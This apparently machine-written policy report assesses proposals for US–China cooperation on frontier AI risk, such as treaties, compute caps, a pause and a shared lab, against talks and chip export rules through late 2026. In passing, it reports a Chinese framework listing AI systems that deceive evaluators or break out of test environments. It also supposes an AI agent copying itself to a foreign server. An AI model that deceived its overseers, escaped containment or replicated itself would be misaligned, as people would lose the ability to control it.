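# Ambitious proposals for US–China cooperation on frontier AI risk, and whether they are overrated

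## The four proposals and the talks held so far

The United States and China are the world's two leading AI powers, and since 2023 researchers, campaigners and some heads of AI companies have urged them to restrain the technology together. They have proposed an arms control treaty, a ceiling on computing power, a joint pause in development and a single laboratory under shared ownership. The two governments have promised only to talk, to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Because of this gap, sceptics call the large proposals overrated, meaning that they get more attention and effort than their prospects deserve. Supporters answer that an agreement can be politically unlikely and still be the one the danger calls for, and both sides could be right.

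### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. One example from 2026 is Mythos, which the US company Anthropic withheld from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Mythos drew attention to AI's cybersecurity threat around the time Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing that May.

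Hackers using a powerful model are a problem of misuse, in which the system works as designed and a person does harm with it. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, and it can happen without a malicious user. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes a November 2026 essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over something a thousand times smarter than people in every field.

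The distinction affects how easily the two governments can cooperate. Criminals and terrorists threaten both from outside, and the two can act against them without giving up much. TAG24 reports that when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a planned AI "protocol" with Beijing in May 2026, he singled out the aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Loss of control, by contrast, would come from the two countries' own laboratories. Campaigners' proposed remedies for it mostly involve building less or building more slowly, which is far harder to ask of a government in a race.

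Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI. Analysts measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. Compute appeals to people who draft agreements because chips are physical objects that an inspector could in principle count, while a finished model is a file that anyone holding it can copy. Washington and Beijing are also already fighting over compute. Bessent says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the H200, from the second tier of the US chipmaker Nvidia's range, remains the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. Three days before Trump and Xi met in November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten access further, including to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power.

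Diplomats also distinguish talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between government representatives, who can commit their countries. Track 2 talks are between non-official experts, such as academics and retired officials. Because these experts do not speak for their governments, they can try out ideas that neither government has to defend, but they cannot make binding commitments. A proposal may be well received in Track 2 talks for years and never reach Track 1.

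### The four proposals

A bilateral AI arms control treaty would bind both countries under international law to limits on the AI systems they build or how they use them, with some way to check compliance. It would follow the model of the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. Under US law, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, but the president can make an executive agreement without that vote.

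A compute cap is an agreed limit on the operations used in one training run, or on the chips a party may hold or gather in one place. It is meant to roughly limit how capable AI systems become, since more compute has generally produced more capable systems.

Under a coordinated pause, both countries would stop or slow frontier AI development for a fixed period or until they met some condition, such as having evidence that developers can control the next generation of systems. Coordination is the most important part of the proposal, because neither country would have to stop while the other continued.

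A shared frontier laboratory would replace today's competing national and company projects with a single institution, run jointly by several states, that would build the most advanced AI. Development would continue, and the members would share the result instead of racing each other to it.

The four proposals overlap. A treaty is a legal form that could contain a compute cap or a pause. A pause would need some measurable line between permitted and forbidden work, and compute is an obvious candidate. A shared laboratory would probably need a treaty banning rival projects elsewhere. The proposals differ most in what each government would have to hand over, so this report assesses them separately.

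### Official contacts since 2024

The table lists the main Track 1 contacts on AI between the two countries, up to early December 2026.

| Date | Place | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | The two governments hold their first dedicated talks on AI |
| November 2024 | Lima | Joe Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
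| September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi set up the dialogue and agree on an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi meet at the Asia-Pacific (APEC) summit and discuss AI again |
| Mid-December 2026 (planned) | Miami | Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit |

TAG24 reports that little further cooperation followed the 2024 statement in the eighteen months between the Lima and Beijing meetings. The leaders then began meeting more often. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* counts Shenzhen as their third meeting of 2026, with another to come in Miami. The G20 summit there runs on 14 and 15 December, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026).

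The public evidence for these agreements is uneven. Bessent announced the Beijing agreement, and Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments also announced the incident channel, a line for telling each other about serious AI incidents. The evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is weaker. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, but VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese summary of the meeting included a general pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

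AI has also reached the leaders' agenda largely through trade talks. On 20 September, days before the Washington summit, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York for economic and trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions the AI part in a single closing sentence. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that Bessent focused on the incident channel in those pre-summit meetings. Bessent is therefore both Washington's chief trade negotiator with China and its representative on AI safety, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could easily stall both sets of talks. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua University, told AFP in May that handling difficult issues like chip exports in separate meetings might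 improve the atmosphere for the AI talks.

Nothing in the table limits what either country may build. The nuclear statement and the reported military understanding concern how states use AI, and the other entries concern communication. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent listed the purposes of the new dialogue before Shenzhen as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a direct line for alerts. A pause or cap on development would be a different kind of commitment.

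### Two meanings of "super intelligence"

The official US name for the dialogue agreed in Washington is the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The name misleads almost anyone who knows the research literature, because the US government now uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, which does not yet exist.

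According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, Trump urged the new term in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, complaining that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and on 29 September he signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to use it. In the clause reproduced in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. An email spam filter would seem to qualify. The definition may still change, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, which ended on 28 November, to propose a new one for Congress to enact.

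Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) immediately warned that the two meanings would cause confusion, and the VOA article on Shenzhen is an example. Its headline uses "SI" for software that armies already have, but it also quotes a member of Congress calling for a ban on "artificial superintelligence", by which she means the hypothetical system that researchers fear. The article also reports that Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. In the research sense, he would be defending that hypothetical system, but in his administration's sense he is defending the AI industry as a whole, which is a more ordinary position.

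Beijing's acceptance of the term is also weaker than the White House suggests. The fact sheet states that both countries agreed to use it. Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reports China's reply that it attaches importance to the US position and respects Washington's wording, which commits China to very little. The existence of a Super Intelligence Dialogue is therefore not evidence that either government has begun to negotiate over superintelligence in the research sense. The rest of this report specifies which meaning applies wherever the word matters.

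### The fit score

Because the proposals differ so much, the fit score rates each one on the same four tests. Each test is worth 0, 1 or 2 points, for a total between 0 and 8.

| Test | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing's stated position | Proposal contradicts it | Position unclear, or none stated | Proposal is compatible with it |
| The US administration's stated position | Proposal contradicts it | Position unclear, or none stated | Proposal is compatible with it |
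| Adoption in the United States | Needs a Senate treaty vote or a new statute | Legal route unclear | Needs neither |
| Lead and lag | Freezes the weaker side's disadvantage or costs the stronger side its lead | Depends on terms not yet settled | Does neither |

To explain the fourth test, suppose one country has ten units of compute and the other has two. A freeze at present levels would hold the second country at a fifth of its rival's compute. A limit of two for both would make the first country give up its advantage, and a limit of ten would make it stand still while the other catches up. Only a limit well above what either side plans to reach avoids the problem, and for now such a limit would restrain neither of them. The size of the actual gap is disputed, but Washington at least believes it is large. Bessent, who has an interest in saying so, told CNBC that China's effort to build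 its own chips is "probably many years behind".

The score is this report's judgement, based on what the two governments have said publicly up to early December 2026, and a single summit could change it. The tests overlap somewhat, because a government that fears losing its lead will usually say so, and a proposal then loses points twice for one objection. A proposal that Beijing rejects can also score 6 out of 8 if it gets full marks on the other three tests, even though it won't go ahead, so the separate marks deserve as much attention as the total.

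Most importantly, the score reflects only a measure's political fit, not whether it is needed. A joint communiqué praising the benefits of AI would probably get all 8 points even though it would protect no one, and a limit that prevented a catastrophe might get none.

This report also applies the four tests to the incident channel, as a comparison case. Both governments have already agreed to the channel, so it should score well. If it doesn't, the tests are more likely to be at fault than the channel. It is still a modest benchmark. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other when one occurred.

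## What the Chinese government has said it wants

China's basic statement of its position is still the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which Xi Jinping announced that October at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Within a week, China's UN ambassador had sent the text to the Secretary-General, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). Later documents and speeches add detail and treat safety as more urgent, but the main demands have barely changed. Beijing wants AI to stay under human control, the United Nations to be central to any global rules, poorer countries to be free to develop and use the technology, and the United States to stop restricting exports.

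These demands do not include a limit on how capable AI may become. In the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), a thirteen-point text from that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked countries to build data centres and computing power faster. Neither text mentions a compute cap, but a government that asks the world for more compute is unlikely to sponsor one.

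### Human control

In the 2023 Initiative, Beijing asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and proposed testing systems according to their risk. The 2025 plan added the sharing of information about safety threats and an emergency response to them. In his July address to the Shanghai conference, Xi (2026, *Full text*) went further and urged countries to keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the *Forum* of Stanford University's DigiChina project, believes this is his first known mention of loss of control in AI specifically. She notes that in January he had raised the danger only for future technologies in general.

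Xi then raised the subject with Trump in Washington in September, saying that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Business Today. In Shenzhen in November he asked for closer coordination to the same end, according to Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent's claim of a military understanding alongside Xinhua's wording, which refers only to keeping AI "under human control".

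"Loss of control" can mean several things. Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese policy sometimes means political control, sometimes cybersecurity and sometimes a preference for domestic technology. She thinks an essay published in the Communist Party's main theory journal the day before Xi's Shanghai speech seems to favour a broad meaning, in which people keep their judgment and power in an age of AI. She thinks it is unclear whether China's leaders share Western safety researchers' worry about systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. American negotiators who hear the phrase may therefore think the two sides agree more than they do.

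Chinese technical guidance is less ambiguous. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from the national standards committee on cybersecurity, lists AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. But the China technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, that the framework is guidance and does not give independent evaluators a legal right to monitor a model throughout training. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China, so most of them would seem not to cover a laboratory that trained a dangerous model and kept it in-house.

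Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing in DigiChina, offers a plausible explanation for the change of tone. While Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as someone else's problem and regulate applications instead. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, those dangers concern China more directly, and a country that wants to lead on AI governance has to talk about them. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or merely opportunistic. Beijing has so far placed only modest requirements on the underlying models, which is a reason not to read too much into the speeches.

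### The United Nations and the new organisation in Shanghai

In 2023 Beijing supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. By 2025 it wanted the UN to be "the main channel", and it backed two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. Bilateral talks with Washington have to accommodate this preference. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the new dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" on 28 September 2026, two days after the Washington summit ended. In the same answer, he repeated that the UN should have the central role.

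China has also created its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi later raised it at a summit of national leaders, according to Fudan University. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO is headquartered in Shanghai, and its stated aim is to promote cooperation, governance and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI.

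Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI. She says China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology have had little success, and she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes in this one. Even a weak WAICO would complicate a US–China deal, though. In the 2023 Initiative, Beijing objected to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries from developing AI. If it agreed with Washington on what everyone else may build, it would have trouble defending that deal to the governments it has just recruited.

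China's preference for the UN also conflicts with American policy. The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen, at a meeting Xi chaired, that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two governments can hold talks without resolving this disagreement, but they would have to settle it before they could set up an inspectorate.

### Access for poorer countries

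In the Initiative, Beijing said that every country, whatever its size or political system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. Xi warned in Shanghai that a widening divide could create a "new historical injustice". He said that over five years China would provide 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars for developing countries, open centres for AI applications with regional bodies such as the African Union, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. The same day, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments released an action plan that covers wider access to computing power and more open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Xi later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

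China has commercial reasons for this generosity. Schaefer sees a rare chance for it to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while cheap, open American alternatives are scarce. China also still counts itself as a developing country, so when it calls for a universal right to develop AI, it is partly claiming that right for itself. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks the developing-country label gets harder to defend as China's economic power grows. But she tells people in Washington who might dismiss the language that they are not its intended audience. Most countries have no frontier lab, so an offer of access means more to their governments than a debate about superintelligence.

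The promise of open access is hard to reconcile with the promise of control, because a developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Schaefer notes that releasing such models becomes riskier as they become more powerful. Press reports in the summer of 2026 suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some Chinese models. Arcesati couldn't tell whether the motive was safety or a fear of leaking know-how.

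### Export controls and the containment fear

Beijing has objected to export controls since its Initiative, in which it condemned "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. In Shanghai, Xi attacked the "overstretching" of national security, a standard Chinese complaint about US chip policy. Chinese commentators often use the blunter word "containment", meaning an effort to hold back China's development itself. Chen Hong of East China Normal University, quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, called the policy "technological containment".

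The idea of containment also affects how Beijing sees proposals to limit AI. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips than American ones, partly because of US government policy. They make up some of the shortage by using chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented capacity in overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

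A joint freeze on compute, even one proposed for safety reasons, would keep China at its current disadvantage, because China could no longer build, buy or rent the chips it needs to catch up. By signing the treaty, China would commit itself to preserving a gap that export controls helped to create.

An equal ceiling on the size of each training run would look fairer, but it wouldn't fully remove the problem. A country with five times as many chips could still run more experiments under the ceiling and far more copies of the finished model. Inspection would raise another difficulty, because inspectors who counted the chips in Chinese data centres would also learn how many had got past the export controls, which the US officials enforcing those controls would like to know.

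After the September summit, Trump said the United States led China by a year or more and that he intended to keep that lead, CBS News reported. His administration has not proposed a joint limit, but a Chinese official who hears an American call for restraint around the same time as new American chip controls has an obvious reason to suspect that it is meant to preserve the American lead.

The suspicion is well founded for a freeze, but much less so for a ceiling near the American level, which Washington, rather than Beijing, would oppose. A deal could also ease the fear by relaxing the export controls, if an American president were willing to do so. Beijing has a bargaining reason to complain, too, since accusing Washington of containment carries little risk and might win some relief. None of the main Chinese texts explicitly applies the argument to a joint cap or pause, so the link is an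 inference, though a fairly direct one.

China's place in the race strengthens the fear. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. A freeze would require China to give up a race it thinks it can still win, whereas a country with no hope of catching up might welcome any limit on the leader.

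### The reply to the November 2026 chip rules

The US Commerce Department issued new chip rules on 16 November 2026, and two Chinese ministries objected the next day. The Foreign Ministry called the rules "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In a statement that appears in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry said the rules departed from the consensus between the two presidents. It threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" and asked Washington to return to consultation.

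Most of this repeated what the Commerce Ministry had said in June, when it responded to an earlier tightening by accusing the US of abusing export controls and disrupting supply chains (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). The November statement was sharper because it warned of countermeasures, whereas in June the ministry had only urged Washington to correct its mistake. Neither ministry threatened the AI dialogue in these statements, and two days later Xi asked Trump for more coordination on AI risk.

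China did not retaliate in the next week. In December 2024 it had banned the sale of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to an earlier round of chip curbs, and a year ago it suspended the ban as part of the trade truce. The suspension was due to expire on 27 November. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment, so it could have retaliated forcefully by letting the suspension lapse. Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension to 10 January, when the rest of the truce expires.

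There are several explanations for this restraint. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg in a report carried by The Straits Times that different US agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington made up its mind. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, also thinks Beijing blames the curbs on divisions inside the administration and sees Trump as its best hope of preventing more, according to The Straits Times. Xi also has domestic reasons to want calm, because a party leadership congress is due in 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and held on to a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move went further.

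The episode is decent evidence that Beijing can complain about chips and keep talking about AI safety in the same week, which improves the prospects of something like the incident channel. It is much weaker evidence that China would accept limits on its own AI development while the controls remain, because no one in the talks has yet asked it to.

### Liu Chong's proposal for a common language of risk

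At the end of September, soon after the Washington summit, the Chinese researcher Liu Chong described what the talks might do first. Liu directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The fullest account here is 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, an article for the South Korean news agency Newspim that draws on the South China Morning Post.

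Liu argues that AI changes too quickly for anyone to fix a clear line between safe and dangerous in advance, so the two countries should not begin with an abstract "red line", a prohibition that holds in all circumstances. He would have them first agree on what the risks are and what to call them, and then on a set of responses that adjusts as the danger changes. They would need to agree on how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which behaviour by a model counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training.

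If an AI agent copied itself from one country to a server in the other, one government might record a software fault and the other an attack, unless they shared terms for such events. With a common scale, both would place the event at the same level, which would determine whether they exchanged a message, restricted the system or halted its training. The incident channel needs a scale like this before it can work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the two governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

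Liu's plan is much less likely than a cap to raise fears of containment. Neither country would have to adopt the other's industrial policy or hand over core technology or model parameters, and the arrangement is meant to survive even if the rivalry gets worse. The plan still leaves room for restraint, since a halt in training is among the possible responses, but Liu does not specify what would trigger one.

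That omission would worry supporters of red lines. More than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state called in 2025 for the UN to set binding thresholds for AI development. Part of the appeal is that a government can't move a binding threshold as easily as an adjustable scale when a rival is about to pull ahead. But a fixed threshold in the wrong place is of little use, and the two sides could start working on definitions now. Liu's plan also leans toward Chinese interests. He wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, on the grounds that most of their best models are closed, and he doesn't want a handful of leading firms to decide how the world governs AI.

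### How far such writers speak for the state

Because of CICIR's ties, officials probably read Liu's work and he is unlikely to publish a proposal that would offend them, but that doesn't make his proposal government policy. Comparing it with the official texts gives a rough check. The 2023 Initiative already contains a gradual approach, management of AI by tiers of risk and respect for differences between national policies, so Liu is mostly elaborating the official line on these points. Shared criteria for stopping a training run do not appear in the Initiative, the 2025 plan or Xi's Shanghai speech, so that part of his argument is at most an idea floated to test reactions.

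The party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, carries more authority than a think tank. In mid-November it published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The China researcher Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the piece does not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

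The national standards committee lists self-improvement among the dangers of AI, but leading figures in Chinese industry talk about it quite differently. Zhipu, one of the country's main AI developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and the chief AI scientist of the internet company Tencent calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence in the research sense. If Beijing ever wanted to limit frontier development, it would have to impose the limit on its own companies as well as negotiate it with Washington.

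## What the US administration has said it wants

Like Beijing, the Trump administration has not offered to limit its own country's AI developers. It wants the United States to stay ahead of China, and it accepts talks on particular dangers as long as they don't threaten that lead. In November 2026 Trump also began talking about joint safety rules, but his administration has not published a text.

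### Staying ahead of China

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025, three days before China released its own. It wanted to speed up development by cutting regulation, build data centres faster, and sell American AI to allies so that they would not come to depend on a rival's technology. China appears in the plan only as a competitor. The White House told officials to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI rules, enforce chip export controls more strictly, and explore location checks to show whether a chip had ended up in a forbidden country. It also called for research on controlling AI systems and for national security tests of frontier models, but it did not propose talking to Beijing about either.

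By the summer of 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk. In a June speech in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reported that he ranked this above safety or unemployment, and that he thought China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. In September, about two weeks before the Washington summit, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

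If Bessent is right about Beijing's motives, a measure that ended the US lead would also remove China's reason to negotiate. He may be wrong, since a government can also want talks because it fears the technology. But his theory explains why the administration sees no contradiction between racing China and talking to it.

Trump said much the same at the Washington summit. CBS News reported him saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had just agreed to the incident channel, so he evidently did not see exchanging warnings as putting on brakes.

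### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent explained what Washington wants from the dialogue in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He presented it as a way to guard against shared risks, mainly by sharing testing methods and incident alerts.

These are exchanges of information, and each government could take part without changing what its companies build. Bessent also said that the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced, which leaves room for something more ambitious later. He then warned that the two countries' interests would not always align and that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

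ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as coming "without a commitment to slow AI development". This is accurate, but the wording is the site's own. In the reported remarks, Bessent neither offers to slow development nor explicitly rules it out.

Bessent came closer to ruling out a pause ten days later, after the Shenzhen summit. Frudd (2026) reports in The Epoch Times that he made the sweeping claim to CNBC that Chinese models were behind any AI-based attack one sees, and said the best defence was for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier". On this view, the race is a safety measure, and a pause would leave the United States more exposed. A supporter of a pause would reply that stronger American models do not protect anyone from losing control of those models, a danger that Bessent's argument about misuse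 by foreign attackers does not address.

### From "globalist regulation" to "joint guardrails"

In his speech to APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump mostly praised the technology, calling it "almost completely good". He said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI [superintelligence]" and would not allow it. Xi, meanwhile, called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

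The word "globalist" suggests that Trump's main objection is to worldwide rules from bodies like the United Nations. His administration does sign international agreements on AI when they suit it. Four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom but not China, signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. But the second half of Trump's sentence is broader, since "anything to control" AI would seem to include a deal between Washington and Beijing alone.

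After the summit he sounded different. According to Frudd, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". On 20 November he told reporters at the White House that the technology "may be too super", and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". The fullest account of that briefing is NPR's, published by KJZZ as *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

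Trump made both remarks on the record, but his word is so far the only evidence that he and Xi agreed on joint guardrails. NPR found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. When The Epoch Times published its article, the White House had not answered its request for comment on what the leaders had agreed. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how even the understanding on military AI would work. The Chinese summary of the Shenzhen talks contains only the general pledge of cooperation on AI.

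Trump may have been describing the military understanding, which Bessent announced on CNBC the same day. He may instead have meant that each country would write its own safety rules and exchange information with the other, which fits the Fox interview better. A negotiated limit on development fits his statements worst, because he had made it a condition that regulation not destroy the industry's value, and he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" in the same briefing where he announced the guardrails.

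Trump also had domestic reasons to sound more careful. NPR linked the announcement to a series of US technology outages, after which he replaced the White House cyber director. Voters from both parties had also shown in the midterm elections that they opposed the unchecked growth of data centres, though Trump still told communities to accept them and make the companies pay. His change of tone could therefore lead to domestic rules without any cooperation with China.

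### The chip rules of November 2026

The administration has been far more precise about what it wants to deny China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, filed new chip rules on 16 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), they took effect on 19 November. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the same day.

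Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies. The rules were less clear on whether those companies could rent the same chips in a third country. BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

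The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes most of that gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule is not a complete ban, because BIS will decide applications case by case. It also exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use. A data centre that already serves such customers above the threshold has 90 days to get a licence.

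National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked data centres so that customers cannot avoid it by splitting work between buildings. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) likewise puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Leading laboratories train on clusters many times larger, so the rule affects Chinese companies well short of the frontier.

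BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. American companies are exempt if the required reports are made. Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration on trusted supply chains one day before BIS filed the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to "undermine the ability" of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. It cites military dangers such as weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage. In effect, Washington has set a numerical limit on its rival's compute and required data centres to check who their customers are. A joint cap would need similar tools but would also apply to American companies, and the administration has shown no interest in that.

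The same rule formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, and with it an export control on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). So the administration is tightening controls on chips while dropping a direct control on the models that companies make with them.

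The remote-access part of the rule may not survive in its present form. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale also points out that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the bill to have that authority. A data centre operator challenging the rule in court would probably cite this.

### Treasury against Commerce

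In a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

Two days before the release, Bessent had criticised Commerce on television over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed broke export control law, and the company has said there is no evidence that it shipped chips illegally into China. Bessent said that his department and several others had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Associated Press, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's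 Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). He had already confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about this in the White House Situation Room (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026).

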